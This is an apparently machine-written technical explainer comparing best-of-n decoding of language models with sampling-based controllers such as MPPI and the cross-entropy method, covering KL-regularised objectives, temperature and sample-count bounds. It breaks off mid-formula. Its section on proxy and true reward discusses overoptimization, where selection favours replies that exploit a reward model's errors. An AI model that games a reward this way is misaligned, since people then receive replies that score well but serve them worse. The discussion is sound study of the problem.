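# Best-of-n decoding of language models as sampling-based control

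## Best-of-n decoding and sampling-based controllers: how each works

Best-of-n decoding is a way to get a better answer from a language model without retraining it. The model writes several answers to the same question, a second program scores each one, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. Sampling-based control is a family of methods for steering machines such as cars, drones and robot arms. A computer generates many possible sequences of movements, simulates where each would lead, and acts on the best ones. It then takes new sensor readings and repeats the process, often dozens of times a second.

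Sampling-based control is older than best-of-n decoding. *Model Predictive Control via Probabilistic Inference* (Honda, 2025) traces it to work on "path integral" control in the early 2000s, while the earliest best-of-n work cited in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) dates from 2020. Both methods require choosing how many candidates to generate and how strictly to select among them.

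One trip can illustrate both methods. A woman asks an assistant built on a language model for directions to the railway station, and the assistant has to send her one reply. Halfway there, her self-driving car has to find a way around a van parked in its lane.

### Sampling replies from a language model

Given the text so far, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To write a reply, it adds one token, recomputes the probabilities, and repeats until it produces a token that marks the end. Under greedy decoding, the model always picks the most probable token, so the same question leads to the same reply. Under sampling, it draws the next token at random according to the probabilities, usually after discarding the least likely tokens, as *Sampling-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025) describes. Best-of-n relies on this randomness,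 because greedy decoding would produce n copies of the same reply.

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by reward, a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Liu and colleagues treat the prompt as the situation and the whole reply as a single action, so the language model is a policy. The base policy is the unmodified model that generates the candidate replies. Control engineers call its counterpart the proposal distribution.

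### Reward models

The system must then choose the best candidate, but for most requests there is no formula for a good reply. People find it much easier to say which of two replies is better than to write an ideal one, and a reward model learns from these comparisons to give each reply a score. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained a reward model for summaries of Reddit posts. They hired people to compare pairs of summaries and released a dataset of 64,832 comparisons. They started with a language model already trained to summarise, added an output layer that produces one number, and trained the model to predict which summary the human had picked.

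The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two replies to the same prompt, then

P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. Training adjusts the model to maximise the likelihood, which is the probability this formula assigns to the choices people made.

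The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 5 to every score would change nothing, and a score of 1.7 has no meaning on its own. Stiennon and colleagues chose the zero point by convention, setting the average score of the human-written reference summaries to 0. The choice of zero point doesn't affect best-of-n, which only compares replies to the same prompt.

The scorer can be a reward model, a test suite for programming tasks, or a checker that compares the final answer to a maths problem with the known one.

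### Best-of-n, step by step

The user of best-of-n supplies a prompt, a base policy, a scorer and a number n. *TreeBoN* (2024) gives the procedure in a form close to this:

1. Draw n replies to the prompt from the base policy, each independently of the others.
2. Give every finished reply to the scorer and record its score.
3. Return the reply with the highest score and discard the rest.

With n = 4, the assistant might draft directions by the ring road, directions through the centre, vague advice to check a map, and a second set of ring road directions that also explains the parking. If the reward model scores the last draft highest, the woman sees only that one.

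A larger n raises the winner's expected score but requires generating more text, a trade-off described in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026). Best-of-n leaves the language model's weights unchanged. Stiennon and colleagues mostly used their reward model as the target for further training instead, which permanently changes the language model. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) describes best-of-n as a strong baseline, partly because it needs no such training.

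Soft best-of-n draws one of the n candidates with probability proportional to exp(score/λ), so it favours high scores but doesn't always choose the highest. λ is a temperature, and lowering it favours high scores more strongly. Language models also have a sampling temperature, which controls how random the next token is. That temperature is part of the base policy and affects the candidates before they are scored. From here on, "temperature" means λ.

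### State, action, dynamics model, cost and horizon

The state is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next. In the car example, it consists of the car's position, heading and speed, and the van's position. An action is a command the controller can issue, such as a steering angle and a throttle setting for the next fraction of a second. The dynamics model is a program that takes a state and an action and computes the next state. Running it on a sequence of actions, one after another, produces a simulated trajectory, which engineers call a rollout.

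The cost function assigns each trajectory a number, which is lower for better trajectories. *Model Predictive Path Integral Control using Covariance Variable Importance Sampling* (Williams, Aldrich and Theodorou, 2015) uses the cost 100d² + (v − 7)² at each instant for a simulated race car, where d measures the car's distance from an elliptical track and v is its forward speed in metres per second. The cost is zero when the car is on the track at 7 m/s. For a drone flying among obstacles, the paper adds a penalty of 1,000 for a crash. Methods that follow the cost's gradient have trouble with such a sudden jump, but sampling methods can handle it because they need only the value of the cost. Reversing the sign of a cost turns it into a score, where higher is better.

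The horizon is how far ahead the simulation runs. In *Information Theoretic Model Predictive Control*, Williams, Drews and colleagues (2017) drove a one-fifth-scale car around a dirt track using simulated trajectories two to three seconds long. Simulating 1,200 trajectories of 2.5 seconds, 40 times a second, required running the dynamics model about 4.8 million times a second, so they used a graphics processor.

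### The model predictive control loop

In model predictive control, the controller observes the state at each step, searches for a good action sequence over the horizon, and executes only the first action. It then observes the new state and plans again, with the horizon moved one step forward. The usual reasons for replanning are that it makes up for errors in the model's predictions and brings in feedback from the environment (Bharadhwaj, Xie and Shkurti, 2020, *Model-Predictive Control via Cross-Entropy and Gradient-Based Optimization*). If a cyclist appears from behind the van, the next plan starts from a state that includes the cyclist.

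The simplest way for the controller to search within this loop is random shooting, which draws many action sequences, simulates each one, and keeps the one that scores best. Apart from the replanning, this is best-of-n with steering commands in place of sentences. Honda notes that the number of samples random shooting needs grows exponentially with the number of inputs to control. MPPI and the cross-entropy method refine it by using several good samples instead of only the best one, which gets more out of the same samples.

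### MPPI

In model predictive path integral control (MPPI), the user chooses the sample count K, the temperature λ, the size of the random perturbations, and the horizon.

1. Start from a nominal plan, usually what remains of the plan from the previous step.
2. Make K copies of it and add random Gaussian noise to every action in each copy.
3. Run each copy through the dynamics model and add up its cost, Sₖ.
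4. Give each copy the weight wₖ = exp(−Sₖ/λ) / Σⱼ exp(−Sⱼ/λ), so that the weights sum to 1.
5. Replace the nominal plan with the weighted average of the K copies.
6. Execute the first action, shift the plan forward by one step, observe the new state, and return to step 2.

Suppose the car has only three sampled paths round the van, with costs 10, 11 and 15. At λ = 1 their weights are about 0.73, 0.27 and 0.005. At λ = 5 the weights are more even, at about 0.46, 0.37 and 0.17. At λ = 0.1 the first path gets almost all the weight, so MPPI is effectively random shooting.

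Williams, Drews and colleagues call λ the "inverse temperature", but it acts as a temperature in the sense used here: with a low λ the controller rejects most trajectories, and with a high λ it approaches a plain average. Their working controller also penalizes each trajectory for control effort and smooths the averaged plan with a filter, because random sampling otherwise makes the steering chatter. The method has changed little since. The vehicle controller in *Robust Path Tracking for Vehicles via Continuous-Time Residual Learning* (2026) uses the same steps of perturbing, scoring, averaging and smoothing, and *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026) also applies only the first action before replanning.

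The average in step 5 can be a sequence that was never sampled. If half the good paths pass the van on the left and half on the right, their average may hit it. Honda lists this as a known danger, and much of the recent research he surveys is meant to prevent it.

### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method (CEM) narrows its search over several rounds before the machine moves. The user sets the number of samples per round, the number of rounds, and the elite fraction, which is the share of samples that survive each round. In one test environment, Bharadhwaj and colleagues used 10 rounds of 20 samples and kept the best 4 from each round, so the elite fraction was one fifth and each search simulated 200 plans.

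1. Start with a broad Gaussian distribution over action sequences.
2. Draw a set of sequences from it.
3. Run each through the dynamics model and compute its cost.
4. Keep the elites, the cheapest few.
5. Compute the mean and variance of the elites and make these the new distribution.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for the chosen number of rounds.
7. Execute the first action of the resulting plan, observe, and start again.

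In the first round, the car's sampled paths vary widely across the road. If the four best-scoring paths all pass the van on the left, the next round draws mostly paths that go left, and by the last round the samples differ only in small details of steering.

CEM has no temperature. It weights all elite paths equally and discards the rest, so the elite fraction controls how sharply it selects, as λ does in MPPI. A smaller fraction selects more sharply. CEM also re-estimates the spread of its samples in every round, while standard MPPI keeps the spread fixed and runs only one round. Programmers freely combine the two methods. The algorithm called MPPI in *A Lightweight Library for Energy-Based Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026) runs for several rounds, keeps only the elites, and weights them with a temperature, so its user has to choose K, λ and the elite fraction together.

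### Open loop and closed loop

An open-loop method fixes its whole output in advance, while a closed-loop method bases later choices on what it observes after earlier ones. Each candidate in MPPI or CEM is open loop because its commands stay the same whatever the cyclist does. The controller as a whole is closed loop because it executes one command, then observes again before choosing the next.

Best-of-n decoding produces each reply open loop. The base policy writes the whole reply before the scorer judges it; the reward model of Stiennon and colleagues, for example, scored only complete summaries. Each token depends on the tokens before it, but this isn't feedback from the world, because the model wrote those tokens itself and they contain no new information about the street. If the ring road is closed, the directions still include it. The loop closes only when the user writes back to complain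 and the assistant answers a new prompt that contains the complaint. An agent that runs a command on a computer, reads the output and picks its next command is closed loop in the same way as the car.

### Proxy score and true reward

The proxy score is the number a scorer assigns, and the true reward, which some papers call the "gold" reward, is the quality that number is meant to measure. The two can differ. For example, people comparing sets of directions may favour long, confident ones, and a reward model trained on their choices will then give a high score to a long, confident reply that sends the driver down a closed street. The human judgments used for training are also noisy. In the summarisation project, the hired labellers agreed with the researchers on 77% of a sample of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with one another on 73%.

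Liu and colleagues write the true reward as the proxy score plus an error term. A scorer with a small average error can still mislead, because selection takes the top-scoring candidate, which may rank first because it is good or because the scorer overrates it the most. When this effect becomes strong enough that the proxy score keeps rising while the true reward falls, researchers call it overoptimization.

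Controllers also rely on two proxies, the cost function and the dynamics model. The cost function may leave out something the passenger cares about, such as how close the car passes to the cyclist. The dynamics model may be wrong, so that a path scores well in simulation because the simulated tyres grip wet cobbles better than real ones do. When the dynamics model is learned from data, the planner exploits the model's errors, which Bharadhwaj and colleagues name as one of the main causes of poor plans.

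Best-of-n and sampling-based control therefore both generate candidates and judge them by a score that may be wrong, yet the practical advice in the two fields differs. For controllers, Honda says that using more samples is often beneficial when the hardware allows it, and he treats λ as a value to tune for each application. For language models, Liu and colleagues warn that a larger n may make it easier to find replies that exploit the reward model's mistakes. Whether one field's lessons about how many samples to draw, and how sharply to select among them, apply to the other depends a good deal on how far the scorer can be trusted and on whether an observation arrives in time to correct a bad choice.

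## Where the two procedures share their mathematics and where they part

MPPI and soft best-of-n both weight their candidates by exp(score/λ) because both approximate the solution of the same optimisation problem. That problem is to find a new policy whose outputs score well on average but which stays close to the base policy.

### Measuring how far a policy has moved

Both fields measure closeness with the KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler. Let p(y) be the probability that the base policy produces output y, and q(y) the probability that the new policy does. Then

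KL(q‖p) = the average of log(q(y)/p(y)) over outputs y drawn from q.

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Two identical policies have a divergence of zero. If the new policy always gives one reply, and the base policy gives that reply one time in a thousand, the divergence is log 1,000, or 6.9 nats. The divergence is infinite if the new policy can produce a reply that the base policy never would. That can't happen with best-of-n, since every candidate comes from the base policy.

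The two fields have different reasons for wanting a small divergence. A language model's base policy can already write grammatical sentences and recall facts, and *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) points out that a small divergence implies the new policy largely keeps such capabilities. In MPPI, the base policy is usually just the previous plan plus random noise, so it has little skill to preserve. Honda describes this base policy as the region the controller searches, and attributes the gap between MPPI's answer and the true lowest-cost plan to the KL term.

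### The objective and its solution

Write s(y) for the score of output y; for a controller, s is the cost with its sign reversed. The problem is to choose the policy q that maximises

(average of s under q) − λ · KL(q‖p).

The temperature λ sets how much the average score must rise to justify moving one more nat from the base policy. At λ = 0.5, it must rise by more than half a point. Beirami and colleagues describe this objective as the core of most methods for aligning language models, including reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. *Model Predictive Path Integral Control as Preconditioned Gradient Descent* (Fazlyab, Sharifi and Wang, 2026) starts from the same objective for sequences of control commands. Some papers instead limit the divergence and maximise the score within that limit, which leads to the same family of solutions, with λ depending on the limit.

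The best policy is the base policy reweighted by the exponential of the score:

q*(y) = p(y) · exp(s(y)/λ) / Z,

where Z, the average of exp(s/λ) under the base policy, makes the probabilities sum to 1. Honda derives this with a Lagrange multiplier, but a shorter proof needs only the definition of KL. Taking the logarithm of q* gives log p + s/λ − log Z, so the divergence of any policy q from q* is

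KL(q‖q*) = KL(q‖p) − (average of s under q)/λ + log Z.

Multiplying by λ and rearranging gives

(average of s under q) − λ · KL(q‖p) = λ log Z − λ · KL(q‖q*).

The left side is the objective. On the right, λ log Z is the same for every q, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the right side is largest when KL(q‖q*) is zero, which happens only when q = q*.

Suppose the assistant from the station example gives vague directions 90% of the time and detailed ones 10% of the time, and the detailed ones score 2 points higher. At λ = 1 the reweighted policy gives detailed directions 45% of the time. The share rises to 86% at λ = 0.5 and falls to 23% at λ = 2, because a larger λ keeps the reweighted policy closer to the base policy, which usually gives vague directions.

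### From the exact solution to a few samples

With two possible replies, anyone can compute q* by hand, but a language model can write far too many replies for that. Sampling even one token from q* would require a sum over every possible continuation of the text so far (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*). The same difficulty arises in control, where the average plan under q* has no usable formula for most realistic costs.

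Importance sampling gets round the problem. The user draws samples from a distribution that is easy to sample, then weights each one by the ratio of its target probability to its sampling probability. Here the target is q* and the samples come from p, so the ratio is exp(s/λ)/Z. The base policy's own probabilities cancel, which is convenient because only the score is left to compute. Dividing each weight by the sum of all the weights removes the unknown Z as well. For n candidates, this gives

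wᵢ = exp(sᵢ/λ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/λ).

These are MPPI's weights, as *ProxPI* (Im, Lim and Lee, 2026) shows in its derivation of the controller. MPPI uses them to compute an average, while soft best-of-n uses them as the probabilities for drawing one candidate as its reply.

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) analyses the method's limiting cases. As λ rises towards infinity, the n weights become equal, and the method amounts to sampling the base policy once. As λ falls to 0 with n fixed, the top candidate takes all the weight, which is ordinary best-of-n. If λ stays fixed and n grows, the method approaches q*, and the remaining KL divergence shrinks in proportion to 1/n. For scores between 0 and 1, the divergence is at most sinh²(1/(2λ))/n. Under this bound, guaranteeing a divergence of at most 0.01 nats takes 28 candidates at λ = 1 and about 550,000 at λ = 0.1. Fewer may be enough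 in practice, but q* is hard to reach at low temperatures because it concentrates on replies that the base policy rarely produces.

### Four candidates and the effective sample size

Suppose the assistant drafts four replies and the reward model gives them scores s of 0, 1, 2 and 2.2. At λ = 1, the values of exp(s) are 1, 2.72, 7.39 and 9.03, which add up to 20.13. Dividing each value by this total gives the weights in the second row below.

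| Setting | Weight on 0 | Weight on 1 | Weight on 2 | Weight on 2.2 | Effective sample size | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 10 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 3.97 | 1.38 |
| λ = 1 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 2.81 | 1.86 |
| λ = 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 1.27 | 2.18 |
| Best-of-n | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2.2 |

The effective sample size is one over the sum of the squared weights. At λ = 1 the squares add up to 0.356, so the four candidates count for about as much as 2.8 equally weighted ones. The effective sample size ranges from 1, when one candidate has all the weight, to n, when all the weights are equal.

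A low effective sample size is a warning sign in MPPI, which controls a system by estimating an average. Im and colleagues note that the estimate becomes noisy when a few simulated paths carry most of the weight, and Honda suggests monitoring the effective sample size and adding samples when it drops. Best-of-n has an effective sample size of 1 by design, however many candidates it draws. Its user wants only one good reply, so the low number isn't a problem as long as the scorer's top choice deserves to be ranked first.

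### The KL divergence of best-of-n

Best-of-n has no λ, but its distance from the base policy has a simple formula. For each reply, let u be the probability that a fresh reply from the base policy scores no higher. If no two replies tie and no single reply is likely, u is uniform between 0 and 1 for a reply drawn from the base policy.

Best-of-n returns the reply with the largest of n such numbers. The chance that all n fall below some value t is tⁿ, so the winner's u has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, compared with a density of 1 under the base policy. Putting the two densities into the definition of KL gives

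KL = ∫₀¹ n·uⁿ⁻¹ · log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) du
= log n + (n − 1) · ∫₀¹ n·uⁿ⁻¹ · log u du
= log n − (n − 1)/n,

because the integral in the middle line equals −1/n.

| n | KL divergence (nats) | Chance that the winner outscores a fresh base-policy reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94% |
| 256 | 4.55 | 99.6% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 99.998% |

The last column is n/(n + 1), which Beirami and colleagues prove is the highest possible win rate. Once n is large, each tenfold increase in n adds about 2.3 nats of divergence, so reaching 10 nats takes about 60,000 samples. The divergence formula contains no scores, so a user can calculate the divergence before generating any text. This isn't possible with soft best-of-n, because its divergence depends on how far apart the scores are.

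For several years researchers, including Stiennon and colleagues in their summarisation project, treated the formula as exact. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound and gave a counterexample. Suppose the base policy answers yes or no with equal probability and the scorer prefers yes. However large n is, the selected policy can only go as far as always answering yes, which is a KL divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats, from the base policy. At n = 16 the formula gives 1.84 nats. It is too high because answers repeat, and drawing yes nine times moves the policy no further than drawing it once.

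The formula is nearly exact for long replies. If no reply has a probability above δ, the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. With δ at one in a million and n = 16, the error is below 0.0005 nats. The formula is therefore reliable for choosing among essays but not among multiple-choice answers.

KL divergence also depends on which policy comes first. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) bounds the reverse divergence, from the base policy to best-of-n, at n − 1 − log n. For n = 16 this is 12.2 nats, compared with 1.84 in the usual direction. Best-of-16 produces only replies that the base policy could produce, but it almost never produces many of the replies that are common under the base policy.

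### Ranking and scale

Best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores, so changing 2.2 to 200 in the example above would leave the winner unchanged. The exponential weights also depend on the gaps between scores. Dividing all four scores by 10 has the same effect on the weights as raising λ from 1 to 10. Either change would make them almost equal.

Adding the same constant to every score changes neither which sample best-of-n picks nor the exponential weights, so Im and colleagues can subtract the lowest cost from every cost to keep the numbers manageable. But a value of λ is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the scores it divides. In simulations, Im and colleagues used λ = 0.1 for a planar arm reaching for a target and λ = 30 for a seven-joint arm avoiding an obstacle.

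For a reward model trained on human comparisons, the Bradley–Terry formula converts the difference between two replies' scores into the probability that a person prefers the higher-scoring one. With two candidates and λ = 1, soft best-of-n picks the higher-scoring reply with that same probability. For the replies scored 2 and 2.2, it is 55%. Best-of-n always picks the reply scored 2.2, although the reward model predicts that 45% of people would prefer the other.

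*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* gives a toy example in which the scale of the scores matters a good deal. The base policy gives three replies with probabilities of 75%, 20% and 5%, and their scores are 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Best-of-4 raises the middle reply from 20% to 50% and the best one from 5% to 19%. The average score rises from 0.09 to 0.24, with a divergence of 0.42 nats. The reweighted policy q* with the same divergence leaves the middle reply at about 19%, raises the best one to 34%, and averages 0.32. Best-of-n uses much of its 0.42 nats to replace a very poor reply with one that is only slightly better, because it considers only the ranking of the scores and not the gaps between them. It comes close to the best achievable trade-off only at around n = 50. Khalaf and colleagues propose a variant, Best-of-Poisson, which draws n at random and comes within 0.007 nats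 of q* when the scores are uniformly distributed.

Relying on ranking alone also has an advantage. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines a reward model's accuracy as the share of output pairs that it ranks in the same order as the true reward. It notes that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n, because the candidate it scores highest is also the best of the n under the true reward.

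Unlike best-of-n, training a language model on the scores depends on the gaps between them. Razin and colleagues compressed the scores of their true reward, a strong reward model standing in for human judges, without changing their order. The compressed scorer had perfect accuracy, but a 2.8-billion-parameter language model trained on it improved much more slowly than models trained on less accurate scorers with wider gaps. Best-of-n would select the same responses with the compressed scorer as with the true reward. Soft best-of-n with an unchanged λ would weight the candidates almost equally, so it would mostly return ordinary samples from the base policy.

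The trained reward models in that experiment fell far short of perfect accuracy, correctly ranking between 59% and 66% of pairs of outputs from the language model itself. Accuracy over all pairs also predicts best-of-n performance only loosely when n is large, because the result then depends on how the scorer orders the few candidates at the very top.

### Averaging and selecting

MPPI averages its samples because it represents its answer as a Gaussian distribution of fixed width. The policy q* can have any shape, such as one cluster of good plans to the left of the van and another to the right, but the Gaussian has only one peak. MPPI can choose only the Gaussian's mean, and the mean that minimises the KL divergence from q* to the Gaussian is the average plan under q*. The weighted average of the samples estimates this plan.

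Averaging sampled paths helps on an empty road. Suppose the cost is the squared distance from the centre of the lane, and one sampled path runs 0.3 metres to the left of it and another 0.3 metres to the right. Their average runs down the centre at a cost of zero, while random shooting can only return one of the two samples, each with a cost of 0.09.

If a van is in the centre, the same averaging can steer the car into it. The basic algorithm simulates and scores the paths on either side, but not the average it executes. Lowering the temperature λ doesn't reliably prevent this, because two equally good paths get equal weights at any λ.

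The problem often goes away as the car approaches. Honda explains that random variation gradually favours one side until a single cluster remains, but warns that this can take too long when the surroundings are changing. One remedy in his survey groups the samples into clusters, averages within each cluster and executes the average that scores best. *Sampling-based Model Predictive Control as Sequential Monte Carlo Inference* (2026) carries the weighted samples from one round to the next instead of fitting a single-peaked distribution to them.

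A decoder can't average replies. No sentence lies halfway between directions by the ring road and directions through the centre, and a reply that mixed the two would send the driver along half of each route. Best-of-n must select one candidate, so it returns a reply that the base policy wrote and the scorer judged in full. It also loses the benefit that averaging had on the empty road, where combining two imperfect candidates produced one better than either.

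### A base policy that moves

MPPI samples around its previous plan, shifted forward by one step. Sacks and Boots (2022), in *Learning Sampling Distributions for Model Predictive Control*, describe the usual procedure as filling the empty last step with a zero or random command. *Sample-Efficient Model Predictive Control via Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the same exponential weights to make several small updates to the sampling distribution, then shifts it forward in the same way. The KL term therefore measures the distance from the latest plan, so a controller can move far from its first guess through a series of small changes.

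Im and colleagues analyse what happens without this carry-over. Some robots sample around the output of a fixed, pre-trained policy, and return to that output at every step. Near the best plan, with a roughly quadratic cost, one MPPI update leaves a fraction

λ / (λ + σ²h)

of the distance to the best plan, where σ² is the variance of the noise and h the curvature of the cost. With all three equal to 1, the fraction is one half. A controller that starts 8 units away and carries its plan forward is 4 units away after one update, then 2, then 1. A controller that goes back to the fixed policy each time gets to 4 units and stays there. This calculation already assumes unlimited samples, so a bigger sampling budget doesn't help.

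Best-of-n is like the second controller. A language model's base policy stays fixed apart from its context, so a second batch of replies to the same prompt comes from the same distribution as the first, however good the best reply in the first batch was. Drawing more samples moves the selected policy further from the base policy, but only at the logarithmic rate in the table above. Shifting the base distribution requires changing the prompt, for example by adding the earlier reply and a criticism of it, or retraining the model.

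The difference also appears in the objective. Fazlyab and colleagues optimise over the base distribution as well, restricting it to a fixed family such as Gaussians because it could otherwise shrink onto one plan and end the search. In best-of-n decoding, the base policy is given and only the selection can change.

### One score for the whole reply

Best-of-n scores only the finished reply and, unlike MPPI, cannot replan partway through, so longer replies require many more samples. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* studies a simplified case in which tokens are independent, each has a score between 0 and 1, and the reply's score is their average. The chance that one reply beats the mean score by ε is at most exp(−2mε²), where m is the number of tokens. A gain of 0.1 therefore takes at least about 7 samples with 100 tokens and at least about 485 million with 1,000. The number grows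 because high and low token scores average out in a long reply, so nearly all replies score about the same. Random shooting has the same problem with long command sequences.

The prospects for best-of-n are better on real text, because tokens depend on one another and an early choice, such as taking the ring road or going through the centre, can determine the quality of everything after it. The paper includes the caveat that neither independent tokens nor an additive score describes a real language model. A controller keeps its search short by planning a few seconds ahead and leaving the rest of the journey to later plans, whereas best-of-n has to find a whole good reply in one draw.

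## Path integral control with a correct model: what more samples and a lower temperature buy

MPPI works best when its dynamics model is exact and its cost function measures what the user cares about. More samples should then help, because no candidate can rank first through a scoring mistake. The benefit is easiest to measure on a linear system with a quadratic cost, where engineers can compute the best controller exactly and compare MPPI with it.

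### A test with a known answer

*Finite-Sample Closed-Loop Stability of Model Predictive Path Integral Control* (Yoon and Kim, 2026) uses one of the simplest such systems, the double integrator, which behaves like a puck on a frictionless track. The state is the puck's position and velocity, and each command changes the velocity. The puck starts at position 5, moving away from zero at speed 5, and the controller has to bring it to rest at zero. Each step costs position² + velocity² + 0.1 × command². The controller plans 10 steps ahead, with λ = 1 and noise of standard deviation 1 on every command. The last planned state carries an extra cost equal to the exact cost of continuing optimally forever, so the short horizon doesn't change the optimal commands.

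The best command is −0.58 × position − 1.55 × velocity. Yoon and Kim ran MPPI 300 times at each sample count, without outside disturbances, and estimated a decay factor from the change at each step in a quadratic measure of the puck's distance from rest. The puck is settling when the factor is below 1 and moving farther from rest when it is above 1.

| Samples per step | Decay factor |
|---|---|
| 10 | above 1 (unstable) |
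| 20 | above 1 (unstable) |
| 50 | 0.995 |
| 200 | 0.939 |
| 500 | 0.929 |
| 1,000 | 0.886 |
| 5,000 | 0.821 |
| 10,000 | 0.755 |
| Exact controller | 0.362 |

The last figure comes from the exact controller's equations, not from simulated runs, so the comparison is approximate. MPPI with 10,000 samples is still far slower than a formula with two coefficients. With random disturbances added, the puck was on average 0.92 from rest after 35 steps with 500 samples and 1.65 with 50 samples, and no run diverged.

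Yoon and Kim attribute the remaining gap to the positive temperature. That can't be the whole explanation, because the factor was still falling between 5,000 and 10,000 samples. The starting state also requires a first command of about −10.6, which a controller whose first plan is all zeros can't reach in one update at any temperature. The updated command is an average of the samples, and 10,000 draws with a standard deviation of 1 almost never exceed 5 in magnitude.

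The paper also proves that, with a low enough temperature and enough samples, the expected distance from rest shrinks geometrically until it reaches a floor set by the disturbances and MPPI's own errors. For the puck, the formula gives a requirement of 153 samples. In the simulations, 30 were enough by the paper's criterion, a decay factor below 0.99, although the 0.995 measured at 50 samples would fail it. The temperature condition is a bigger problem, because with the benchmark's matrices the published formula gives a bias at λ = 1 more than three times the permitted size. The figure of 153 is therefore only a rule of thumb here.

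### Temperature bias and Monte Carlo error

Let u∞ be the command MPPI would issue with unlimited samples. The error in the actual command then splits in two:

u(MPPI) − u(best) = [u∞ − u(best)] + [u(MPPI) − u∞].

The first bracket is the temperature bias. At a positive λ, even the worse plans get some weight, so the average stays partway between the nominal plan and the best one. For a quadratic cost and a single command, the remaining fraction of that distance is λ/(λ + σ²h), as in the previous section, where σ² is the noise variance and h the curvature of the cost. Yoon and Kim derive the same result for whole sequences of commands. The bias is zero if the nominal plan is optimal, and it shrinks as λ falls. Reducing the noise at a fixed λ increases the bias, because the samples then stay close to the nominal plan.

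The second bracket is the Monte Carlo error, which comes from estimating an average with a finite number of random samples. It shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the sample count, so halving it takes about four times as many samples. Lowering λ usually increases it, because fewer of the sampled plans have significant weight.

Suppose a plan consists of ten commands, and its cost is half the sum of their squared distances from 1. MPPI samples around a plan of zeros with noise of standard deviation 1.

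| λ | Each command with unlimited samples | Remaining bias | Draws per effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 22 |
| 0.3 | 0.77 | 0.23 | 2,500 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 480,000 |

The last column gives the number of draws equivalent to one draw from the reweighted distribution q*, or one effective sample. At λ = 0.1, q* occupies a small region in which all ten commands are close to 1 at once, and random noise rarely lands there. Carrying the plan forward from step to step helps, but even with a perfect nominal plan, one effective sample would take about 6,350 draws at λ = 0.1, compared with about 4 at λ = 1.

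A user with a fixed sample budget therefore can't simply lower λ. At λ = 1, even a million samples would leave the commands at about half their correct size, because the bias doesn't depend on the sample count. At λ = 0.1, the answer from a thousand samples would rest on one or two lucky draws. The puck experiment was close to the second case, with an average effective sample size of about 1.5 out of 500.

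A positive temperature can be optimal. *Optimality and Suboptimality of MPPI Control in Stochastic and Deterministic Settings* (Homburger, Messerer and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two uses of the method. In the original theory, real disturbances act on the machine through the same channel as its commands, and the size of the disturbances and the penalty on control effort determine λ. The exponentially weighted average is then the exact optimum. Most engineers now add the noise only to search, and the bias arises because the formula still accounts for disturbances that don't exist.

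Honda illustrates the hedging with an old example from path integral control, in which a spider can cross a pond by a narrow bridge or walk around it. The spider should take the bridge if it is sober and walk around if it is drunk. MPPI at a high temperature plans as if the machine moved unsteadily, like the drunk spider, which is sensible if the machine really does.

### How fast each error shrinks

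The earlier results each dealt with one of the two errors. Homburger and colleagues studied the bias with unlimited samples. They multiplied λ and the noise variance by the same factor β² and proved that the error in the commands is of order β² and the excess cost of order β⁴. Halving β cuts both settings to a quarter, the error in the commands to about a quarter, and the excess cost to about a sixteenth. The excess cost shrinks faster because the cost is flat near its minimum, so a small error in the commands raises it very little. The proof needs a smooth cost, no constraints and no random disturbances, so it does not cover the crash penalties that make sampling attractive.

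In *Sampling Complexity of Path Integral Methods for Trajectory Optimization* (2022), Yoon, Tao and colleagues calculated how many samples are needed to keep the Monte Carlo estimate of the command within a chosen distance of its target value, with a chosen risk of failure. They also showed that the expected cost of the sampled trajectories bounds the variance of the estimate. According to Honda, this line of analysis leaves out the influence of temperature and tends to overestimate the number of samples needed.

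Lei, Nešić and Pu (2026), in *Finite sample guarantees of MPPI*, bound both errors for the same controller. Their cost function can have several valleys and sharp corners. They assume that:

- commands stay within fixed limits, so that costs do too;
- a small change in the commands causes only a limited change in cost;
- exactly one plan is best, and plans far from it cost more by a definite margin;
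- the sampling distribution has some chance of landing near the best plan.

For the bias, choose a small radius r and a larger radius R around the best plan. The distance between the unlimited-sample plan and the best plan is then at most

R + (2√(mT) · u_max / p(r)) · exp(−(γ(R) − L·r)/λ).

m is the number of commands per step, T is the number of steps, and u_max is the largest command allowed. p(r) is the chance that a sample lands within r of the best plan, γ(R) is the least extra cost of any plan further than R from the best one, and L is the steepest slope of the cost. The bound holds whenever γ(R) exceeds L·r. As λ falls, the exponential term goes to zero and we can choose smaller r and R, so the bias also goes to zero. The bias falls more slowly when p(r) is small, so it helps to use a sampling distribution that puts more probability near the best plan.

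For the Monte Carlo error with K samples, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the distance from the unlimited-sample plan is at most

4 · u_max · √(mT/(Kδ)) · exp(C²/(2λ²)),

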